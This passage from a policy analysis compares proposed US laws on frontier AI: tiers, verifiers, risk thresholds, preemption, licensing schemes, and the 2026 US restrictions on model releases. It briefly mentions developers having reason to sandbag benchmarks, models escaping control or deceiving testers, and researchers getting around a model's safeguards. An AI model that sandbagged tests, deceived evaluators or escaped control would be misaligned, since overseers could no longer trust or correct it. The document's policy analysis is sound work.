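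An auditor needs relevant expertise and financial independence from the developer, but no licence. A verifier needs a licence from the Under Secretary, who must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete. The licence can also be revoked if models it has verified prove insufficiently safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems. Losing the licence is the main sanction for poor work, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

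The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must send a further report within seven days.

Developers would choose their own verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market. King traces the idea of such a market to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. King expects verifiers to compete on their reputation for competence, but also on speed and price, which don't make an assessment more rigorous. A developer might also prefer a lenient verifier. The Under Secretary could revoke that verifier's licence,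 but perhaps only after its leniency had allowed a dangerous release.

There may also be too few qualified workers, since Brundage and colleagues estimate the specialised workforce at a few hundred. The bill allows for this by giving very large developers at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on work.

An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop a release. The bill penalises a developer that fails to answer the verifier's recommendations, but it doesn't expressly penalise one that answers without acting on them. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, so the effect of an unfavourable assessment would depend largely on how strict those regulations were.

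### What counts as acceptable risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to California's list of weapons. It also covers a model's help with a weapon even if that help isn't expert-level, as long as the help isn't publicly available.

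The threshold applies to a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model committed 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes.

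This standard has the advantage of allowing some risk, which any useful model is likely to have. It also partly answers ARI's objection that no existing law requires a framework's practices to be adequate. But it might not require a developer to take cheap precautions. In this example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion. Read literally, the definition doesn't require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. A test that compared the cost of each safeguard with the harm it prevents would require it.

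The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit are not the ones at risk. And it requires verifiers to estimate numbers that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of disaster in the example were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected harm would be $60 billion and the model would fail.

### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer in any tier could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency and reporting duties. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a framework 30 days late could cost $30 million. The same limit applies to a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier or give it access. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports could sue. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only large developers face civil penalties.

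The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its developer's size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally have a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

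A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers have no verifier, so the Secretary would have to learn of such a risk another way, such as from an incident report.

### One company's path through the tiers

The Under Secretary would apply the money tests on the first day of each month. An invented company, Larkfield, starts in January 2029, after the bill's initial grace periods have ended. It spends $60 million a month on AI, rising to $800 million in January 2031. Its revenue is $4 million a month from September 2029, rising to $400 million in January 2031.

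| Date | AI spending, past 36 months | Revenue, past 36 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | $0.12 billion | None | Starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP; becomes a frontier developer |
| 1 September 2029 | $0.48 billion | None | Releases the model and publishes a transparency report |
| 1 June 2030 | $1.02 billion | $36 million | No change, because revenue is too low |
| 1 October 2030 | $1.26 billion | $52 million | Becomes large; framework, auditor and registration due by 30 December |
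| 1 December 2031 | $10.24 billion | $4.46 billion | No change, because revenue is too low |
| 1 February 2032 | $11.78 billion | $5.26 billion | Becomes very large; verifier due by 1 May |

Larkfield has 90 days to meet its new duties each time it first enters a higher tier. Its framework and first auditor are due on the same day, so the auditor may have almost nothing to check at first. Once Larkfield becomes very large, it could release several models before a verifier begins work. The verifier's first report might not arrive until about November 2032, nine months after Larkfield entered the tier.

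The monthly test still responds faster than the state laws, which use revenue from the previous calendar year. Companies would leave the higher tiers more slowly, because the bill counts three years of spending. If Larkfield cut its AI spending to $100 million a month from February 2032 but kept its revenue, its 36-month total would stay above $10 billion until the test on 1 May 2034, when the company would return to the large tier. Because it has trained a frontier model, it would remain at least a frontier developer unless the government raised the compute threshold above 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

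### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending without new legislation, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review them and publish a decision on whether to raise any. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would not excuse earlier violations.

The power to raise thresholds would let the government release companies from duties as training runs grew and inflation made the dollar figures easier to reach. Because the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, a small developer could plan knowing that only Congress could extend the law to cover it. This limit would also keep a single official from greatly expanding the reach of a law that carries daily fines.

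But the bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in training efficiency. Greater efficiency is often a reason to lower a compute threshold. At Barnett's slowest estimated rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. If the Under Secretary found that models of that size had become dangerous, they could keep the threshold where it was but could not lower it to cover those models.

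Raising the compute threshold would also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 FLOP and a dangerous model then appeared at 3 × 10^26, restoring the old threshold would probably take an act of Congress. A cautious official might therefore refuse to raise it, even if many harmless models had crossed it. King recommends letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold.

### Models below 10^26 FLOP

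The bill places no duties on a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. King considers this a strength because the great majority of AI companies would have no new work. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte saying the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". With a new regulator and few qualified verifiers, there is a good case for starting with the companies most likely to reach dangerous capabilities first.

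The drawback is that a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could fall outside the law entirely, even if its developer had billions in revenue. The developer would not have to test the model or report the theft of its weights. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the model unless it derived from a frontier model already under such an order.

That exception covers modified versions of the frontier model and models trained after the order largely on the frontier model's outputs. If the Secretary suspended a frontier model, its developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so an unrelated company that had already distilled the model could probably continue to sell its version.

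King suggests also counting a model as frontier if it scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. The bill doesn't require smaller developers to run these tests, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already develops methods for evaluating advanced models, could test their models once they were public. For an open-weight model, though, that might be too late to prevent copies from spreading.

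States would have little power to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws already in force. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors from its harms.

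The ban has no end date and covers developers of AI models of any size. California's legislature said it might need further legislation if smaller models became dangerous, but under the ban it could no longer require their developers to publish risk assessments or report incidents. King defends preemption as a way to spare companies duplicate or contradictory rules. For models below 10^26 FLOP, state rules could still contradict one another, but the bill creates no federal duties for them to duplicate.

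## Rival drafts for a US federal law: OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation

Two AI companies and an advocacy group have each drawn up a plan for a federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces and criticises it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Anthropic published a framework on 10 June and turned it into a draft bill for members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August.

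| | OpenAI blueprint | ARI blueprint | Anthropic draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No figure | A model above 10^26 FLOP, and $100 million a year spent on training | A model above 10^25 FLOP; the June framework added a company-size test |
| Who checks | Federal evaluators and private auditors | Government examiners, later with accredited private firms | Private evaluators that certify themselves |
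| Who can stop a model | No new power | Senior officials, then a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws | Displaced for "the same frontier safety risks" | Remain, but a company can satisfy some by meeting federal rules | Displaced for disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

### The top tier and its duties

OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define which models or companies belong in the top tier. It would require a government evaluation of "the most capable frontier models" before release, yearly audits for "large frontier developers", and regular assessments for developers above capability thresholds it doesn't specify. These could be three different groups. The blueprint doesn't adopt the figures of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue from the California, New York and Illinois laws, though they are an obvious starting point because OpenAI wants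 Congress to build on those laws.

OpenAI also says the law should not create unnecessary barriers for startups. Khan replies that nobody can judge whether it would until the threshold is fixed and it is clear who pays for compliance. Until then, the audits and evaluations could be a costly barrier for any startup that reaches the top tier.

Most of the duties OpenAI proposes resemble those in the state laws, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A newer duty is to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure this or loss of control. OpenAI would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop the methods with the companies it will evaluate. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", which several duties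 depend on. Khan warns that definitions can take years, citing a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022 and that still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI partly anticipated this criticism. It describes its recommendations as guiding principles and wants CAISI to build expertise before it takes on new responsibilities. That is reasonable for a blueprint, but if Congress imposes duties, it has to specify who must meet them.

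ARI's draft would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Unlike the state laws, it could therefore put a startup with no revenue in the top tier. But a developer that stopped training would leave the tier within a year, even if millions of people still used its model. And if the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run falls below $100 million, a company could build such a model without entering the tier.

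Under ARI's proposal, a regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. ARI wants the review because efficiency gains may let models that use less compute match today's frontier models. This is a reason to lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not let its regulator do.

Covered developers would need a safety framework that addresses five risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. Unlike the state laws, ARI's plan would have the government set minimum standards for these frameworks. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but could not reduce the margin of safety.

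Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. The reports would include figures such as the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous research and the share of its output that people check. This partly avoids the measurement problem that Khan identifies, because companies can calculate these figures before anyone agrees on how to measure recursive self-improvement.

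Anthropic's plan covers a narrower range of risks than ARI's. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework would require developers to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. They would publish summaries of the results, hire an independent evaluator to review them and protect their model weights. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The October draft bill also requires outside evaluation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but better on company security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research.

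### Who checks the developers

OpenAI would have each large developer hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the rules and its own framework. CAISI would certify other private assessors and evaluate the most capable models itself. Khan questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials could probably start sooner, and the companies they assess wouldn't be paying them.

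ARI takes the approach that Khan suggests. Government staff would test the models, and a standing team would inspect each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal standards. Accredited private firms could later help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge the frameworks itself.

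If enough capable firms emerged, each developer would first choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, the developer would choose one firm for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules would give firms less reason to be lenient.

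ARI's plan depends on the government hiring people whom AI companies also want. Khan estimates that the June discussion draft in the House implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects specialist staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power. ARI concedes that officials probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as the law covers more companies.

Anthropic's draft relies on private evaluators from the start. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

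The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would require verifiers to hold a federal licence.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes before a release but could not block it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Federal agencies would be barred from using frontier models that had not been evaluated, so companies that sell to the government would have some reason to wait for the evaluation.

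Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department block a model, but only through a court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of damage or casualties above the thresholds in California's law, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but the draft wouldn't require it.

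Anthropic has reason to worry about arbitrary orders. According to ARI, in June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, both without a formal licensing law. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the use of courts in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino compared the process to emergency action on workplace and chemical hazards, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government can never use the power. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage and casualty thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to stop a model first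 and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible.

ARI's plan does this while limiting the risk of abuse. Named senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If the government was wrong, a company might lose a few days of sales, whereas under Anthropic's draft people could remain exposed to a dangerous model while the government prepared its case.

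### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft was that it was too weak, but David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it covers too many companies. In October, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

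Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. Smaller developers, in his view, would have to pay for safeguards meant for more advanced systems, a cost that large companies could absorb more easily.

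Whether the draft would cover startups depends mainly on whether it has a company-size test. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, the test in Anthropic's June framework covers developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Huxiu applies this test to the October draft and names five companies that would meet it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Cimino calls the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests but doesn't prove that the size test carries over.

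That test makes the objection about startups mostly wrong. A company that earns $50 million from AI and spends $200 million on research would be exempt even if it trained a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sacks would have a much stronger case without the test, because a well-funded startup could afford to train a model using 10^25 FLOP at the European Commission's 2024 cost estimate.

Even with the size test, the law could cover companies far from the frontier. Suppose a maker of coding tools earns $600 million a year from AI and trains its own model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would be in the top tier alongside developers that use more than sixty times as much compute. More companies would enter the top tier as the industry grew if the dollar figures stayed fixed. Sacks's "eventually" is therefore fair, although most people would not call companies of this size startups.

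A higher threshold would only postpone the problem. If 10^27 FLOP is typical of leading models today and training compute grows at the rate Epoch AI estimates for training costs, 10^26 will be a hundred times below the leaders in less than two years. The wide gap is also only weak evidence that smaller models are safe. At the rates of efficiency improvement that Barnett collected, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match today's leading models in about one to four years.

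Amodei cited biological attacks, loss of human control and widespread job losses in his call for legislation. The first two support a threshold that stays fixed as the leading developers advance, because those dangers remain when better models appear. Job losses depend more on how widely businesses use AI, so a compute threshold is a poor way to address them.

Sacks also disagrees with Amodei about how dangerous AI is. In September, Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Someone who thinks the risk is small will want regulation to burden few companies, regardless of where the technical evidence puts the threshold.

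Lawmakers could address both concerns by starting light duties at 10^25 FLOP and adding the expensive ones later. Incident reports and a short summary of safety tests would cost the coding company little and would let regulators see whether models of that size were becoming dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also adds duties in steps, but its first step is at 10^26 FLOP.

### How preemption can leave smaller models without rules

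When Congress preempts state laws, it has to decide which developers get federal duties and which state laws those duties replace. If it displaces state rules for more developers than it regulates, some developers will be subject to neither the federal duties nor the state rules.

The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could have removed some developers' state duties without replacing them. Its lowest tier covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Yet it could have displaced the frontier laws of all three states for three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. California requires a startup with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to publish a basic transparency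 report and report incidents. Under the draft, the startup could have lost those duties and gained no federal ones. The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue test for its lowest tier, which solved the problem for this startup but not for developers whose models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's wording could leave a similar gap. It would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" as the federal law. A small model that helps someone make a biological weapon arguably poses the same risk as a large model that does, so a state might be unable to regulate either. Khan expects years of litigation unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

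Even for the largest developers, state laws could also end before their federal replacements are ready. Congress can displace state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that are supposed to replace them. OpenAI proposes preemption only once the federal framework is "in place". This would prevent a gap only if "in place" means that the federal rules work, not just that Congress has enacted them.

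In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that courts should interpret preemption narrowly, resolve ambiguity in favour of the states, and leave states with full authority if there is no strong federal law. ARI's conditions for a federal law use almost the same words. But the October draft would displace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without giving a federal agency the power to strengthen the federal rules that replace them. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

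After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said the existing draft preserves state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. People could therefore still sue over a smaller model, but only after it had harmed them. The planned changes would not clearly let a state require safety tests for a model below the federal threshold.

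Raising the threshold to satisfy Sacks would widen this gap unless Congress also narrowed preemption. If Congress raised it to 10^26 and still preempted state rules for all AI developers, the fifteen or so models that CSIS counted between the two thresholds would be subject to no federal duties on catastrophic risk, and states could not impose the usual ones.

ARI's draft avoids the gap by leaving state laws in force. A developer can satisfy a state requirement by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal requirement covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. A developer below the federal threshold has no such federal requirement to meet, so any state rule still applies to it in full. The federal law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the state laws would remain in force if it did expire.

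The drawback is that small developers, which have the fewest lawyers, could face different rules in many states. This is mostly a future problem, because the three state frontier laws place almost no duties on developers below 10^26 FLOP. If states began to regulate those developers, Congress could replace their rules with one set of light federal duties.

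## Proposals that require permission before training or release

None of the laws and drafts described so far requires a licence, the strictest duty a law can place on the top tier. A developer can normally release a model unless the regulator intervenes, but under a licensing rule it must wait for approval, even if the regulator is slow or unsure.

A government could require a licence at four points:

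- A compute licence covers anyone who holds a large number of AI chips, so the regulator knows who is able to train a powerful model.
- A training licence comes before the training run. It can prevent a dangerous model from existing at all, but the regulator has to decide from plans.
- A release licence comes after training, when officials can test the model. By then thieves may have stolen the weights, and the developer may already be using the model internally.
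- An application licence covers a product that someone builds on the model, and lets the regulator check changes that make the model more capable.

### The 2023 paper behind later proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the company supported licensing. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for an approval system. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues described what such a regime might involve in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not all endorse every claim.

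The paper starts from three problems. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without anyone noticing, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and the capabilities can spread quickly once someone steals, copies or publishes the model. A licensing requirement lets a regulator act before a developer breaks the rules, whereas fines can only come afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They presented it as one option alongside voluntary certification and a regulator with powers to investigate and fine.

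Their release licence resembles drug approval because the developer must first show that the model meets set safety standards. They also saw a case for a training licence, because a stolen model can do damage before its release, and some developers may never intend to release theirs. To get this licence, a developer might have to protect its model weights from theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States already has similar rules in other fields: experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

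The paper sets no threshold for licensing, but suggests starting with models trained on "some very large amount" of compute, then adding less advanced ones as regulators learn which training runs produce dangerous capabilities. It would leave narrow models, such as one that designs toxic chemicals, to more targeted laws. It recommends that developers of other general models follow many of the same basic practices, including risk assessments and outside scrutiny, without needing a licence.

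### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes requiring developers to get a licence before training any model above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Developers would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that became unacceptably dangerous.

Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP per second of computing capacity would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The threshold is low enough that about 100 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each would reach it, and those chips would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid notice by renting from many small providers, but it would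 also cover a university with a modest cluster.

Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic if the application didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities, so most companies would file a form and not have to wait. The brief doesn't explain who would check that a company had described its changes correctly.

Developers below the thresholds would need no licence, but ControlAI would ban certain systems of any size. Nobody could build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, that can escape its designated environment, or that develops or improves other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would stop a small company from using one model to generate training data for another. ControlAI would also ban building any system without a safety case, which is more than the EU or any US state requires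 of its top tier. A developer that broke these bans could lose its licences, be forced to delete its systems and face prosecution.

### The Center for AI Policy's levels of concern

*Model Legislation* (2024) introduces a much more detailed bill, which the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. The bill would have a new federal agency sort models into four levels. Mowshowitz goes through the text section by section in *RTFB*.

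| Level of concern | How a model first qualifies | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP | Register the training plan, test the model every month, and stop training and report if it scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
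| Extremely high | The agency writes a definition within a year | Meet deployment rules that the agency writes within 30 months |

In the middle of this scale, developers must test models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the results determine whether they need a permit. The developer of a fairly cheap model can continue without one until the model proves dangerous. But the lower compute threshold would need regular cuts as training became more efficient, or dangerous capabilities would appear in models that nobody had to test. Developers would also have a reason to make their models score badly on the tests. The bill makes sabotaging a benchmark a minor crime, which Mowshowitz considers too lenient.

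Three randomly chosen officials, with help from technical experts, would score each permit application within 60 days. The officials could attach conditions, such as an outside audit or insurance. A company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Each permit would be narrow. A deployment permit, for instance, would cover one version of a model and one group of users, and the company would have to apply again if either changed substantially.

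The bill offers a fast track for specialised products such as self-driving cars, weather forecasts, fraud detection and image generators. Their developers would fill in a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objects that the danger depends on what the underlying model can do, whatever its stated purpose. Another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, gives the example of a model trained to predict supply and demand, which might learn a great deal about the rest of the world to do it well.

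The bill does not exempt open-weight models at the high level, but it rules out automatically refusing them a permit. Applicants for a deployment permit earn credit for being able to trace misuse, limit later modifications and shut the model down, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Mowshowitz concludes that no open-weight model at this level could reasonably get a permit.

The criminal penalties give a developer that expects a refusal a reason not to apply for a permit. Training a model after the agency refuses a permit is a felony, while working on one without applying is only a misdemeanour.

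The bill also includes emergency powers to suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier AI work altogether. The group's director, Green-Lowe, points out to a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that these powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) proposed a narrower bill. It exempts narrow AI with limited applications and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. For everyone else, independent auditors would certify that a model's safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

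### Testing as a condition of release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing framework in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a milder bill they introduced in the US Senate that September, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They would have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a system without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

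Under the bill, the department would test models for dangers such as loss of control, deception and use by foreign adversaries, and give the developer a report. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. It also doesn't specify how long a developer must take part, so it is unclear whether a company could release a model while testing continued.

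It is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers anyone who substantially modifies a system above the threshold for commercial use. A start-up that made major changes to an open-weight frontier model for commercial use would therefore have to submit it for testing. Developers of smaller systems have no duties. The department could propose a different definition, with a higher or lower threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

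The testing is partly a way to find out whether licensing is necessary. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the department would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### How the US government held back models in 2026

While these bills were pending, the Trump administration began to control releases without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that provided for voluntary reviews. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted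 partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

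On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos, stayed offline, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

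OpenAI received a request, not an order, and launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an 8 July Axios report that officials had cleared a wider launch. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

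The legal basis for the order to Anthropic was weak. The Commerce Department cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But Mayer Brown points out that, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users receive a model's answers, not its weights. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory might distil a model from enough answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude a program's machine-readable code, even though people can reverse engineer that too. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

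Outsiders know even less about the criteria. The order to Anthropic came after a US company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. O'Brien reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of that research, found that Fable posed no risks beyond those of other public models. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

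The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people familiar with the policy who said that it exempts open-weight models. If so, a company could release an open-weight model outside the framework even if the model was as capable as one that officials had held back.

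Acting without written tiers let the government move within days, while a panel under the 2024 bill could take two months. The Center for American Progress concedes that the government may also have had good reason to act. But a developer could not know before a launch whether it needed permission, what it would have to prove or how long it would wait, and no one could check that officials treated rivals alike. The think tank imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

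### The objections, and whether a narrow top tier answers them

Licensing could protect large companies from competition, because they can most easily afford the lawyers and safety staff an application requires. Anderljung and colleagues accept this risk and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. The 2024 bill would have increased the risk by giving credit for an applicant's resources and reputation. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that secret rules can also favour large companies, which were the main ones to see the White House framework.

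This objection is much weaker if only the top tier needs a licence, since most start-ups would never need one. It still applies to a start-up that reaches the frontier, which would have to satisfy a regulator that already knew its rivals well.

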